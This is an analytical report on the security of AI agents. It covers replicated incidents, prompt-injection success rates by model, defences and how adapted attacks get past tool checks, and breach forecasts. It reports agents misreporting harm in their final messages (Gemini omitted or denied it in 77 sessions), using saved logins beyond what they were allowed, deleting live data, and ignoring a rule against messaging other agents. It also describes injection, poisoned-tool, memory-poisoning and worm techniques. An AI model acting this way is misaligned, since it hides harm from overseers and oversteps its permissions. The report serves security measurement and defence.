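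effect = P(harm with the hazard) − P(harm without it)

In the Medicare replication, agents used a saved login to enter the portal's restricted area in 14 of the 15 sessions with the hazard and in none of the 30 control sessions.

Ordinary code checks files, database rows and sent mail to determine whether harm occurred. The agents' own accounts would have been unreliable. Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 136 sessions, and in 77 of them its final message omitted or denied the harm. A company that relied on those messages to find breaches would have missed more than half of them.

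### How often current models repeat the harm

Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek ran each version of each replication three times. They caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions. This difference is hard to explain by anything other than the hazard.

The harm recurred in 89% of the study's 108 replications, but the five current models reproduced it in only 57, or 53%. In another 23, it recurred only with older or weaker models, and in 16 more it recurred after the researchers gave the agent extra turns or added details, such as whether the product displays images. The 89% figure is therefore a good sign that the news reports were broadly right about what an agent could do, but about a fifth of the replications involved mistakes that the five current models no longer made.

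The 18% to 33% range applies only to replications, each of which contains a trap that has already caused trouble somewhere, so it is not the chance that an agent will do harm at work. Suppose one ordinary task in 10,000 contains such a trap, and an agent falls into a quarter of them. Then *q* is one in 40,000. Nobody has measured how common the traps are, so *q* for a real company can't be calculated from the study.

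The setting mattered far more than the model. Differences between replications account for 75% of the variation in harm, and differences between models for only 2%. All five models caused harm in 18 replications, and none did in 51. A company would therefore probably gain more from separating its test database from its live one than from switching models. The model still made a difference in some replications. Agents wiped the live rows in about half of the Replit sessions, but GPT-5.6-luna, one of the two OpenAI models, did not wipe them in any of its 60 repeat sessions.

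### Accidents, injections and poisoned tools

Prompt injection caused only 2 of the catalogue's 72 incidents with real-world harm, and 62 had no attacker. By contrast, 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on shipped products were prompt injections. A second model labelled the 72 incidents without seeing the first labels, and for 66 of them it gave the same answer on whether there was an attacker.

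The experiments partly bear this out:

| What caused the harm | Replications | Harm rate, lowest to highest of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 48 | 20% to 31% |
| Text from a stranger, as in prompt injection | 43 | 0% to 28% |
| A malicious or altered tool or package | 13 | 49% to 73% |

Wang and colleagues correctly conclude that replications without an attacker caused more harm than prompt injection for all five models, though the gap for DeepSeek's model is one percentage point. Poisoned tools should also count as attacks, and when they are included, attacks caused more harm than accidents for three of the five models. When an agent installs a poisoned tool at its user's request, it follows the set-up steps as the tool's author intended, so nothing looks suspicious. Similarly, in the LiteLLM compromises, developers installed a package they had good reason to trust.

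The current models resisted well-known injections much better. Twelve replications of public exploits such as EchoLeak caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. In a later round, five of the eight exploits that the researchers reran succeeded against the older GPT-4.1-mini. Developers have made progress against published attacks, which are easier to defend against than unpublished ones.

### Which defences worked

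The researchers also ran about half of the replications with defences from the original reports or the vendors' fixes. For some defences, they wrote an adapted version of the attack that performed the same harmful action in a different form. The totals below add up the results for the five models.

| Defence | Sessions with harm | Sessions with harm after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
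| Checks on tools, such as lists of allowed actions, narrow credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

The tool checks failed mostly because they covered only one form of an action. One scanned outgoing messages for account balances but missed the same balances in an attached file. A check can be strict in the right place without adding much burden. In one replication, a tool changed after the user had approved it. Harm followed in 15 of 16 sessions when the software recorded only the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it checked that the description had not changed.

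The perfect score for confirmation is a best case, because the simulated user approved only actions that the task required. Real users are probably less careful, since few of Anthropic's paid testers refused a plainly dangerous command. With confirmation, GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks, compared with 94 of 234 without a defence, but the other four models finished a larger share with confirmation than without it. Tracking data looks like the best of the four defences, since it still worked when attackers adapted and let GPT-5.6-luna finish 18 of 27 tasks, though it would not stop an agent from deleting the wrong folder.

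Warnings that named the hazard made accidents less common. The researchers took the replicated accidents that each model had repeated most often, with harm in 85% to 98% of sessions, and added a note after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then caused harm in only one of 40 sessions, and the other models did so in at most 62%. A neutral note of the same length left harm at 83% or more, and repeating the user's rule left it at 67% to 80%. But the researchers could write these warnings because they already knew the hazard. A company that knew its tests would erase the live database would move the database instead. Toolmakers could use the idea more easily, for example by having a deletion command show what it is about to delete and that the deletion can't be undone.

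Rules also failed in a replication of the first step towards the Hugging Face break-in. Agents that couldn't finish their task found a message board that nobody had told them to use. After the researchers added a rule against messaging other agents, 39 of the 50 agents that lacked a key they needed still posted on the board.

### Limits of the rebuilt incidents

The researchers chose incidents from public reports using a fixed rule that favoured those with the strongest evidence, so the replications aren't a random sample of what goes wrong. AI models also did most of the searching, labelling and building. To check the replications, the researchers had another model rebuild 11 incidents without seeing the first versions. The overall harm rates were almost the same, 11 of 30 sessions and 11 of 33, but the two versions agreed in only 6 of the 11 cases on whether the incident recurred. The averages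 are therefore more trustworthy than the result for any single incident.

The sessions were also short, limited to 10 to 26 turns. Of the 12 replications that never worked, seven were deletions or cloud operations whose reports contain little detail about what led up to the harmful command. Such experiments probably miss some of the trouble that agents cause after being stuck for hours.

To partly check how realistic their tests were, the researchers ran ten of the destructive cases in two real products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. Both products deleted files in all three runs of one case, which involved placeholders for files stored in Apple's cloud. Neither caused harm in the other nine cases, and in the Replit case both asked for permission first. The results were close to those from the researchers' own software, which supports the realism of their tests for these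 two models, but the check covered fewer than a tenth of the replications.

### Injection success against fixed and adaptive attackers

AgentDojo, a 2024 test, introduced a design that many later tests resemble. It gave agents everyday jobs involving mail, chat, travel bookings and bank accounts, planted instructions in what the agents read, and ran each job with and without the planted text. Later tests differ mainly in whether the attacks are fixed in advance or come from an attacker who watches the model's responses and tries again.

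Gray Swan, a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers, has a community of more than 23,000 people who try to break AI systems (Gray Swan, 2026). Anthropic used 1,130 attacks from one of Gray Swan's competitions in the July 2026 system card (a developer's report on tests of a new model) for Claude Opus 5. All the attacks had worked well across several models.

| Model | Success with one attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
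|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Not given | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not given | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Not given | 43.9% |

Anthropic has an interest in this ranking, but it tested its own models without extra safeguards and its rivals' models through their public services, which may include such safeguards. Gray Swan's public tracker, which it says it funds without the developers' money, showed an even wider range in December 2026. Attackers succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The rate for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.7%, according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Nvidia's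 model did poorly even though Nvidia had helped Gray Swan develop 12 of the tracker's other tests, so there is no sign that the partnership improved its score.

A fixed set of attacks becomes easier over time, as developers learn to resist it. Anthropic has dropped one older test because its models were at or near the best possible score. Its system card therefore also reports attacks that improve with practice:

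| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% (23 of 40 scenarios) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Using a computer's screen | 200 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Web browser | 10 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

The percentages are shares of all attempts, and the brackets show how many scenarios had at least one success. Opus 5 did far better in every setting, but part of its lead in coding may be because the attacking program had been refined against earlier models and not against Opus 5.

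The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its optimistic title on the zero in the last row. That result applies to Anthropic's own product with its strongest safeguards on, and without them about one attempt in 27 worked. With zero successes in 129 scenarios, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3%, by the usual 95% rule of thumb (3 divided by 129). That would be a very good result, and it is consistent with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

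Comparing attack success rates from different tests can give a badly misleading picture of the trend. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood every attack in a coding test in February 2026. The newer Opus 4.8 failed 7% of the time in a different coding test, the one described above. Opus 4.8 is unlikely to be that much weaker than Opus 4.6, so the difference probably comes from the attacks and scenarios used.

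Academic work shows the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a defence in which researchers trained small models on varied attacks and taught them to check whether each action served the user's request. Off-the-shelf attacks on AgentDojo's tasks worked less than 0.5% of the time against these models, but attackers who rewrote their text about 250 times still succeeded at up to 4 of 40 known weak spots. The researchers also found that a larger collection of training attacks could produce a weaker defence, apparently because it contained thousands of rewordings of a few tricks. The model trained on 7,132 attacks failed up to 19 of 40 tests, while the one trained on 4,282 failed up to 11. That difference could be chance, but the pattern held in three of their four set-ups.

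Attack success rates mean little without task completion rates, because some defences block legitimate work along with attacks. A detection tool called PromptGuard blocked one attack slightly more often than the trained defence did, but the agent it protected finished only 16% of its users' tasks.

### From one attempt to a hundred

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

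1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, in 100 attempts and about 95% in 300. We can test the assumption of independence against published results. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat.

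| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.6, using a screen | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% |
| Opus 5, using a screen | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% |

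The formula predicts too many successes in every row because some scenarios are much weaker than others. In the last row, all of the roughly 15 successful attempts were in one scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts worked. In each of the other 13 scenarios, all 200 attempts failed.

The number of victims depends on this unevenness. Suppose criminals make 100 attempts on each of 1,000 companies, and the average chance of success per attempt, *p*, is 1%. If every company is equally weak, about 634 suffer at least one breach. If 100 companies have a 10% chance per attempt and the rest are safe, only those 100 suffer breaches, about ten each. A company can't tell from a system card which group it belongs to, so it has good reason to test its own set-up.

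Anthropic argues that its tests are harsher than reality, since a real attacker doesn't know how the target has set up its system and risks detection with each attempt. This is persuasive for a system that a company built for itself, but less so for the wholesaler's email assistant, because a criminal can subscribe to the same product and practise in private. He could then send each customer a single email that already works, and *p* for that email would be far higher than any average in a system card.

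### Four demonstrations in July 2026

In about ten days of July 2026, four teams published four ways that AI systems can be used against their users. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Manifold Security found that another browser extension could fake a user's consent and make Claude for Chrome read the user's mail, documents and calendar. Vedomosti's *Четыре исследования выявили возможности для взлома ИИ-моделей* (2026) summarises the other three. One team found that an email can plant false instructions in an agent's long-term memory. Katie Paxton-Fear and colleagues needed fewer than ten harmful examples to make a model write insecure code while the model appeared to work normally. The security company PromptArmor found that updates often add new functions to connectors and that users have no control over this.

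Four publications in ten days are not evidence that breaches are becoming more frequent, because researchers choose when to publish. But the demonstrations show that a system with a low injection rate can still have weaknesses that the tables above don't measure. The browser assistant received what looked like a real click from its user, so it would have obeyed even if its model refused every injected instruction. An updated connector can also widen access without any hostile text.

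PromptArmor also runs its own test, *FrontierBreach*, and advertises successful attacks on leading models from every provider. It says the test is the only one known to succeed against Gemini 4 Carbon. That claim is out of date at best, because Gray Swan's tracker has since reported a 2.5% attack success rate against the model within 15 attempts, according to iAfrica.

### Common faults in the research

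*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed all 72 papers published at leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024 that centred on language models. It found at least one of nine pitfalls in every paper. About half of the papers tested the models' own security or safety, and the rest used models for jobs such as finding software flaws.

The finding that each of the 72 papers had at least one pitfall is less serious than it sounds, because some pitfalls are hard to avoid and the reviewers also counted those that affected only part of a paper or were only likely to be present. It is more worrying that the papers discussed only 15.7% of their pitfalls, because readers can't allow for weaknesses they aren't told about.

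Several of the nine problems also apply to the newer work. A model's name can cover several versions, so a rate measured for GPT-5.6 Sol through its public service may not hold a month later. Results from small models may not hold for large ones, which is a risk with the varied-attack defence because the comparison of training sets used a model with only about four billion parameters. Test material may also have been in a model's training data. To check for this, Wang and colleagues showed three models the opening of each replication, and the models named the right incident for only 12 of the 108.

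### Are models improving fast enough?

At the growth rates estimated earlier, *p* has to fall by about a third in a year to keep breaches by attackers level, or by 78% if attempts per system also triple. From Opus 4.8 in May 2026 to Opus 5 in July, the success rate within 15 fixed attacks fell by 64%, and the rates for adaptive attacks fell by 88% to 92%. On the adaptive tests, Anthropic therefore exceeded the 78% yearly reduction in two months. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate fell by only 4%, which is less than even the one-third reduction.

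Newer models aren't always more resistant, either. Without safeguards, 29.7% of the browser attacks succeeded against Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic introduced between its two Opus models. That was almost as many as succeeded against Opus 4.8. Fewer than 1% succeeded against the cheaper Sonnet 5. Resistance to injection seems to depend on what a developer trains for, and it doesn't automatically increase with ability.

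Customers also have to switch to the better model. If a new model cuts *p* by 92% and the old systems don't change, about 85% of systems must switch for the average to fall by 78%. A small group of weak systems can cancel much of the gain. If nine in ten systems ran Gemini 4 Argon and one in ten ran Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the average success rate within 15 attacks would be 11.5%. Even if no attack on Gemini succeeded, the average would fall only to 9.4%. Attackers would presumably also learn to look for the weaker systems.

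There is less evidence of progress on accidents. Wang and colleagues tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 63 of their replications, about half of which presumably had no attacker. It caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models on the same cases. The researchers' 95% interval for the 12% figure is 9% to 18%, so the new model may be no better than the best of the five. If *q* fell by a fifth, as a drop from 15% to 12% would suggest, and the number of systems grew by 48% with the same number of tasks each, accidents would still rise by about 18%.

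## Published forecasts and the evidence that would test them

Nobody has measured enough of the breach model's inputs to calculate next year's total, so the published forecasts rest mostly on judgement. The best known come from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the research firms Gartner and Forrester, and Simon Willison, the programmer who named the lethal trifecta. One of Willison's forecasts has already proved wrong. Most of the others are worded so loosely that people could disagree about whether they came true.

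### A wave like the one from SQL injection

SQL injection caused a wave of breaches, and David C of the NCSC warned on 8 December 2025 that "a similar wave of breaches may follow" if companies build AI into most of their applications without designing for prompt injection. He gave no number or deadline. The agency had suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025).

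SQL injection peaked about twelve years after it was first described. Prompt injection got its name in 2022, so at the same pace it would peak around 2034. The peak could come sooner, since companies seem to be adopting AI quickly, but few breaches in 2026 would be little evidence against David C.'s forecast. The forecast is also hard to disprove, because he would still be right if companies heeded his warning and no wave of breaches came.

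The NCSC sells no security products, and David C tells readers to beware of any that claim to "stop" prompt injection. But a security agency that misses a danger usually gets more blame than one that raises a false alarm, so it has some reason to lean towards warning.

### Gartner's quarter of all breaches

Gartner (2024) predicted on 22 October 2024 that by 2028, "25% of enterprise breaches will be traced back to AI agent abuse" by outsiders or malicious insiders. Gartner's explanation included criminals and disgruntled employees who create their own agents to do harm. Those AI-enabled attacks could target any computer, not only a language model system.

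In June 2026, Gartner (2026) repeated the share and the year but described a different event. A quarter of breaches would now come through "agent-based attack surfaces", because companies manage machine identities (the accounts and credentials that software uses) badly and lack suitable policy controls. The change matters for several kinds of breach:

| Event | "AI agent abuse" (2024) | "Agent-based attack surfaces" (2026) |
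|---|---|---|
| A criminal builds an agent that breaks into an ordinary server | Apparently yes | No |
| Thieves use tokens stolen from a chatbot's vendor, as with Drift | Unclear | Probably yes |
| The wholesaler's salesman has the assistant mail him the contracts | Yes | Unclear |
| An agent deletes a live database by mistake, as at Replit | No, since nobody abused it | Probably yes |

Even with one fixed wording, it isn't clear which data would test the forecast. Verizon has the largest set of breach records, but it has no category for AI agents. A quarter of its latest 22,000 breaches would be about 5,500. The Agent Incident Registry probably contains at most 110 breaches of LLM systems that caused harm, from more than four years of searching, though it surely misses a great many. Even so, for agents to account for a quarter of breaches within about two years, either their small share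 of known breaches would have to grow enormously, or investigators would have to start noticing breaches they now overlook.

Some of Gartner's other forecasts would be even harder to score. Gartner (2025) predicted that improper use of generative AI across national borders would cause more than 40% of AI-related data breaches by 2027. Checking this would require a full list of AI-related breaches and the cause of each. Gartner's *Predicts 2026* expects that, through 2027, abuses of agents built for particular tasks will cost four times as much as abuses of systems with several agents. Nobody publishes either cost. In March 2026, Gartner (2026) forecast that, by 2028, half of companies' effort in responding to security incidents would concern custom-built AI applications.

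That last forecast is about labour, and it could come true without many breaches. If AI applications were involved in a quarter of incidents and each of those incidents took three times as much work as an ordinary one, they would take up half of the effort. All of these forecasts are about shares or ratios, so they could come true even in a year when the total number of breaches fell.

### The only forecast of a rate

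In April 2026, Gartner (2026) forecast the share of companies' generative AI applications that will have security incidents. It expects 25% to have at least five minor incidents a year by 2028, up from 9% in 2025, and 15% to have at least one major incident a year by 2029, up from 3% in 2025.

These figures imply at least 45 minor incidents per hundred applications in 2025 and at least 125 in 2028. The share of applications with five or more minor incidents would grow by about 41% a year, and the share with a major incident by about 50% a year. If the number of applications also grows, the total number of incidents would rise faster. This forecast contradicts the idea that LLM systems are becoming safer as they spread more directly than the other forecasts do.

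The announcement defines neither "minor" nor "major" and gives no source for the 2025 figures. A public chatbot could have five minor incidents in a single morning if blocked injections count, but 9% looks very high for 2025 if only confirmed data loss does. A company could also change its own figures by choosing whether to count ten assistants as one application or ten.

The choice of denominator could even reverse the trend. According to another forecast, by Gartner (2026) in April, the average company in the Global Fortune 500 will use more than 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. Suppose such a company suffers one breach a year throughout, and the share that comes through agents rises from 1% to Gartner's 25%. Then the rate falls from one breach per 1,500 agents a year to one per 600,000:

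2025: 0.01 / 15 = 1 in 1,500

2028: 0.25 / 150,000 = 1 in 600,000

The company would have 25 times as many breaches through agents, but the average agent would be 400 times less likely to cause one. The 1% is an invented starting point, but if the number of agents rises 10,000-fold, the rate per agent falls from almost any starting point. Both forecasts could therefore be right, and a security director could cite only the rise in breaches while an agent vendor cited only the fall in the rate per agent.

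Companies that follow Gartner's advice may also help make its forecast wrong. Gartner analyst Aaron Lord tells them to treat any use that combines sensitive data, untrusted content and outside communication as a "no-go zone". This combination is also called the lethal trifecta, and avoiding it would rule out the wholesaler's email assistant as its vendor designed it.

### Forrester's public breach

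Forrester's *Predictions 2026*, published at the start of October 2025, predicts that "An agentic AI deployment will cause a public breach and lead to employee dismissals." For the forecast to be correct, both the breach and the dismissals must happen by the end of 2026.

The first is probably met. Attackers used Meta's account-recovery chatbot to take over as many as 20,225 Instagram accounts in 2026. The chatbot was a deployed product, it changed accounts by itself, and the case became public. The break-in at Hugging Face is a weaker match because OpenAI was testing its agents, and a test may not count as a deployment.

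The second condition is much harder to check, because companies seldom announce why they dismissed someone. Nobody seems to have publicly tied a dismissal to any of the well-known cases. Forrester thinks such dismissals would be unfair, since a breach of this kind results from a cascade of failures rather than one person's mistake. Unless a dismissal comes to light, the fairest assessment is that the breach happened but the forecast as a whole remains unconfirmed.

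Some reports strengthened the forecast when they repeated it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Forrester* stayed close to the original, referring to a "publicly disclosed" breach. But SecurityBrief New Zealand's *Forrester forecasts agentic AI breaches & quantum spending surge by 2026* (2025) changed it to the first public breach from agentic AI. Under that wording, the forecast had arguably failed before 2026 began, because Replit's agent deleted a customer's database in July 2025. Chen's *Forrester Says an AI Agent Will Cause a Major Enterprise Breach* (2026), published on the website of a company that offers trials of an AI risk product, changed it to a "major" breach. People may disagree about whether 20,225 accounts is enough to make a breach major.

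Even if Forrester's forecast clearly came true, that would be little evidence that agents are becoming more dangerous. At least one breach can become more likely as more companies use agents, even if each company becomes less likely to suffer one. If 1,000 companies each have an independent 0.1% chance of a public breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach is 63%. With 10,000 companies at 0.05% each, it is 99.3%. Forrester also wrote that generative AI had already caused several breaches, so another within a year was fairly likely.

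### Willison's missing disaster

In *AI's Security Crisis*, a mid-2025 episode of the podcast Screaming in the Cloud, Willison said he was "very confident" that prompt injection and related problems would cause a headline-grabbing breach within six months. He wrote on 13 August 2025 that he had recorded the episode a few weeks earlier, so the deadline passed by about February 2026. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, published in December, Willison (2025) was still asking whether anyone would care about prompt injection when no such case had caused real economic harm.

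Willison (2026) renewed his forecast in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, predicting a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents within a year. The comparison comes from an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who applied the sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea of the "normalization of deviance" to AI. People who break a safety rule without consequences come to treat breaking it as normal, as NASA did before it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Willison lets coding agents do nearly anything on his own computer, and he feels safer each time nothing goes wrong. The worst outcome he described was a worm, an injection that takes over a programmer's agent and adds itself to the software packages the programmer publishes.

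In the same post, Willison admitted that he makes a forecast like this about twice a year and that it has failed each time. On 29 November 2026, he posted an index to a podcast recorded on 16 November. One chapter is called "The Challenger disaster that didn't happen: prompt injection". He made the index with Claude's help, but he presumably agrees with the heading. The Hugging Face break-in has a separate chapter, so he doesn't seem to count it as the disaster he predicted. Someone who regards the Instagram takeovers as prompt injection might disagree that the disaster didn't happen, since the takeover of more than 20,000 accounts could well be headline-grabbing.

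Laplace's rule of succession shows how much the failures should count. If an event has never happened in *n* equal periods, the rule puts its chance in the next one at 1/(*n* + 2). Eight half-years passed between the naming of prompt injection in 2022 and November 2026. If the disaster happened in none of them, its chance in the next half-year is 1 in 10, which is far from "very confident". But the rule treats all periods alike, and agents had much broader access in 2026 than in 2022, so 10% is probably too low.

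Parts of the worm already exist. Cline, which makes a coding agent, had Claude sort the problem reports that strangers posted on its public code page. Willison explains that Claude's instructions included each report's title, so a title written to manipulate Claude could make it install a stranger's package, which could then run any code its author chose. Willison also quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who describes a second part. OpenAI's agents, working in separate test environments, left each other instructions in a shared store of software packages, and those instructions changed what the other agents did. Green argues that if agents passed such messages through email or shared documents, they would have the ingredients of a worm.

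### The case for a slower rise

In mid-2025, Willison thought he had seen no criminal use of these attacks because few people had connected agents to enough valuable data to interest a criminal. That explanation was reasonable then but is weaker now. By mid-2026, many more large companies were scaling agents, yet prompt injection still had very few known victims. If low use had been the main obstacle, more victims should have started to appear.

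A sceptic can also argue that criminals who can buy stolen passwords have little reason to wait for a worm, and that models have become much harder to fool. Attackers who adapted their prompt injections succeeded about 90% less often against Claude Opus 5 than against the model Anthropic had released two months earlier.

Commercial interest is another reason to doubt these forecasts. Gartner (2026) forecast in August that the market for securing AI would reach almost $4.8 billion in 2027, 68.7% more than in 2026, and almost $7.7 billion in 2028. Gartner sells advice to the companies that do this spending, and it ends its April forecast by pointing clients to a paid report. Forrester recommends its own security framework in the same paragraph as its forecast. Sellers of security products then repeat the numbers. The forecasts may still be right, because people who work on a problem all day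 may be the first to foresee it. Commercial interest also can't explain all of the alarm, since Willison sells no security product, yet he made the most confident forecast, which failed.

A lack of reported victims is reassuring only if someone would have noticed them. Suppose a year passes without a public case of theft by prompt injection in an email. If each victim had a 20% chance of discovering the theft and making it public, there were probably no more than 13 victims, because with 14 or more the chance of no public case would be under 5%. If each victim's chance was 2%, the same 5% threshold would allow up to 148 victims. A 2% chance doesn't seem unreasonably low for a theft that looks like an assistant's ordinary work.

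The sceptical case also covers only prompt injection. Most known victims lost data through stolen tokens, poisoned packages or agents that overstepped, and better resistance to injection does little to prevent these. By 10 October 2026, Willison had filed 20 posts under "accidental cyberattacks", on agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that attacked real organisations or interfered with their sites. None of the four forecasters had described breaches from AI developers' own tests and training. They also seem to have overestimated the danger they did describe, at least in how soon it would arrive. A slow rise therefore looks quite plausible for prompt injection, but much less certain for breaches as a whole.

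### Measurements that would decide it

Gartner's change of wording shows why a forecast needs to keep the same definition of a breach until its deadline. The forecast also needs a denominator that companies can't easily inflate. Counting actions is better than counting agents, because a company can split one agent into a hundred without doing a hundred times as much work. A severity scale should measure what somebody took, changed or destroyed, not what was only accessible, as most of the records at McHire were.

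Detection is probably the most neglected measurement. A company could hire testers to stage, say, 100 harmless thefts through its assistant and see how many its security team notices. Dividing the real breaches found by the share of staged ones noticed gives an estimate of the true number:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches found | 12 | 18 |
| Staged thefts noticed | 30% | 60% |
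| Estimated breaches | 40 | 30 |

The count rises by half while the estimated number of breaches falls by a quarter. The estimate is reliable only if the staged thefts are as hard to notice as real ones. If they are clumsier, the team will notice a larger share of them than of real thefts, and the estimate will be too low.

### What the reporting laws leave out

Governments can force companies to disclose breaches, which no survey or catalogue can do. In their original wording, the main European and American duties are as follows:

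| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Organisations responsible for personal data | Breaches of personal data, within 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Price lists, source code and model keys; no separate category for AI |
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems and of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents, such as deaths, major damage to property or violations of fundamental rights | Most office assistants and most small thefts |
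| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | "Critical safety incidents", usually within 15 days | Nearly all thefts from customers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most powerful models | Similar incidents, within 72 hours | As in California; no reports for 2026, since it starts in 2027 |
| US securities rules | Companies listed on American markets | Cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors, within four business days of deciding that they do | Private companies and small breaches; no separate category for AI |

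The two state laws concern catastrophes. Under SB 53, even the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The behaviour of OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face might fall under another clause, which covers models that deceive their developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe, but the theft of 300 mailboxes through an email assistant's vendor would not. The EU AI Act has a similar gap, because an email assistant for a machine-parts wholesaler is unlikely to be a high-risk system, and most of the rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet.

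The GDPR covers far more of the breaches that ordinary companies suffer. If a criminal steals the wholesaler's customer list, the company must normally tell the regulator, whether the thief used an injected email or a stolen password. But the regulator may record both as hacking. Adding a question to the form about whether an LLM system held the data, gave access to it or took the action that caused the breach would turn tens of thousands of yearly reports in the Netherlands alone into a usable series. Securities filings could help measure severity, because a company must describe the likely effect on its finances. However, they will cover only the largest breaches and would never include one at the wholesaler, even if it ruined the company.

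None of the five laws requires a company to report how many agents it runs, how many actions they take or how many attacks it blocked. Reports under these laws could therefore provide a partial count of breaches and some information about their severity, but not a breach rate per agent, action or attempted attack.

### How a new duty could double the count

Suppose 1,000 breaches of LLM systems happen every year in one country, and companies discover half of them. At first, companies have to report only the breaches that involve personal data, and half of the companies comply. Companies voluntarily report 5% of the other breaches they discover. Then a new law requires them to report every breach of an LLM system, and they report 85% of the discovered breaches that don't involve personal data.

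| | Breaches a year | Discovered | Reported under the old rule | Reported under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With personal data | 600 | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| Without personal data | 400 | 200 | 10 | 170 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 160 | 320 |

The official count doubles, although nobody has suffered an additional breach. Average severity also appears to fall. If breaches of personal data cost €100,000 on average and the others €20,000, the average reported breach costs €95,000 under the old rule and €57,500 under the new one. It would be accurate to report that the count had doubled and the average cost had fallen by about two-fifths, but both changes would result from the new rule and not from any change in security.

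The regulator can easily correct for this by also publishing, for at least one year, how many of the reports would have arrived under the old rule. In this example, that number is still 160. The Dutch regulator did explain that a rule change accounted for most of the 50% rise in 2024, which readers could not have learned from the totals alone.

### Three questions with fixed rules

Forecasters could avoid most of these problems by agreeing on how to score forecasts before making them. The three sample questions below concern the total, rate and severity of breaches.

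*Will at least twice as many breaches of LLM systems begin in 2027 as began in 2026?*

- An event counts if a person or program read, changed, destroyed or took data or systems without the owner's agreement, and an LLM system was the target, served as the channel or overstepped.
- The victim, a supplier, the developer, a regulator or a court must have confirmed it. Demonstrations on a researcher's own account, blocked attempts and attacks that merely used AI don't count.
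- A campaign counts once, however many victims it has, and belongs to the year of the first unauthorised access.
- For each year, the judges count what became public by the end of the following year. They leave out anything that became public only through a reporting duty that began after 1 January 2026.
- Two judges search the same fixed list of sources without seeing each other's decisions, and a third settles disagreements.
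- The answer is yes if the count for 2027 is at least double the count for 2026. If fewer than 20 breaches qualify for 2026, the question is void.

The waiting period delays the answer until at least January 2029, but a shorter one would miss cases like Anthropic's January incident, which took eight months to become public. The minimum of 20 guards against a result caused by chance. If breaches occur independently, doubling from 5 to 10 breaches is a rise of 1.3 standard errors, compared with 2.6 for doubling from 20 to 40. The rules can't correct for journalists looking harder for breaches in the second year, so the question measures only confirmed public breaches.

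*In a fixed panel of 5,000 companies, will breaches per million agent actions fall by at least half from 2028 to 2029?*

- During 2027, an insurer or regulator draws the panel at random from companies that run an agent with access to mail, files or customer records. Companies stay in the panel if they change products, and the judges drop any that close from both years.
- An action is one completed tool call that reads from or changes another service, according to the company's logs.
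- The definition of a breach is the same as in the first question, except that each affected company counts separately and a breach doesn't have to become public.
- Each year, testers stage 1,000 harmless thefts and deletions across the panel. The judges divide the number of breaches found by the share of staged ones that the companies noticed.
- The answer is yes if the corrected rate for 2029 is at most half the rate for 2028.

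The panel has to be this large because breaches are rare. If 2% of companies have a breach each year, a panel of 300 would have about 6, and a drop to 3 could easily be chance. A panel of 5,000 would have about 100, and a drop to 50 would be about four standard errors. A breach at one supplier could still affect hundreds of panel members at once and outnumber all the others, so the judges should also publish the rate without the largest campaign.

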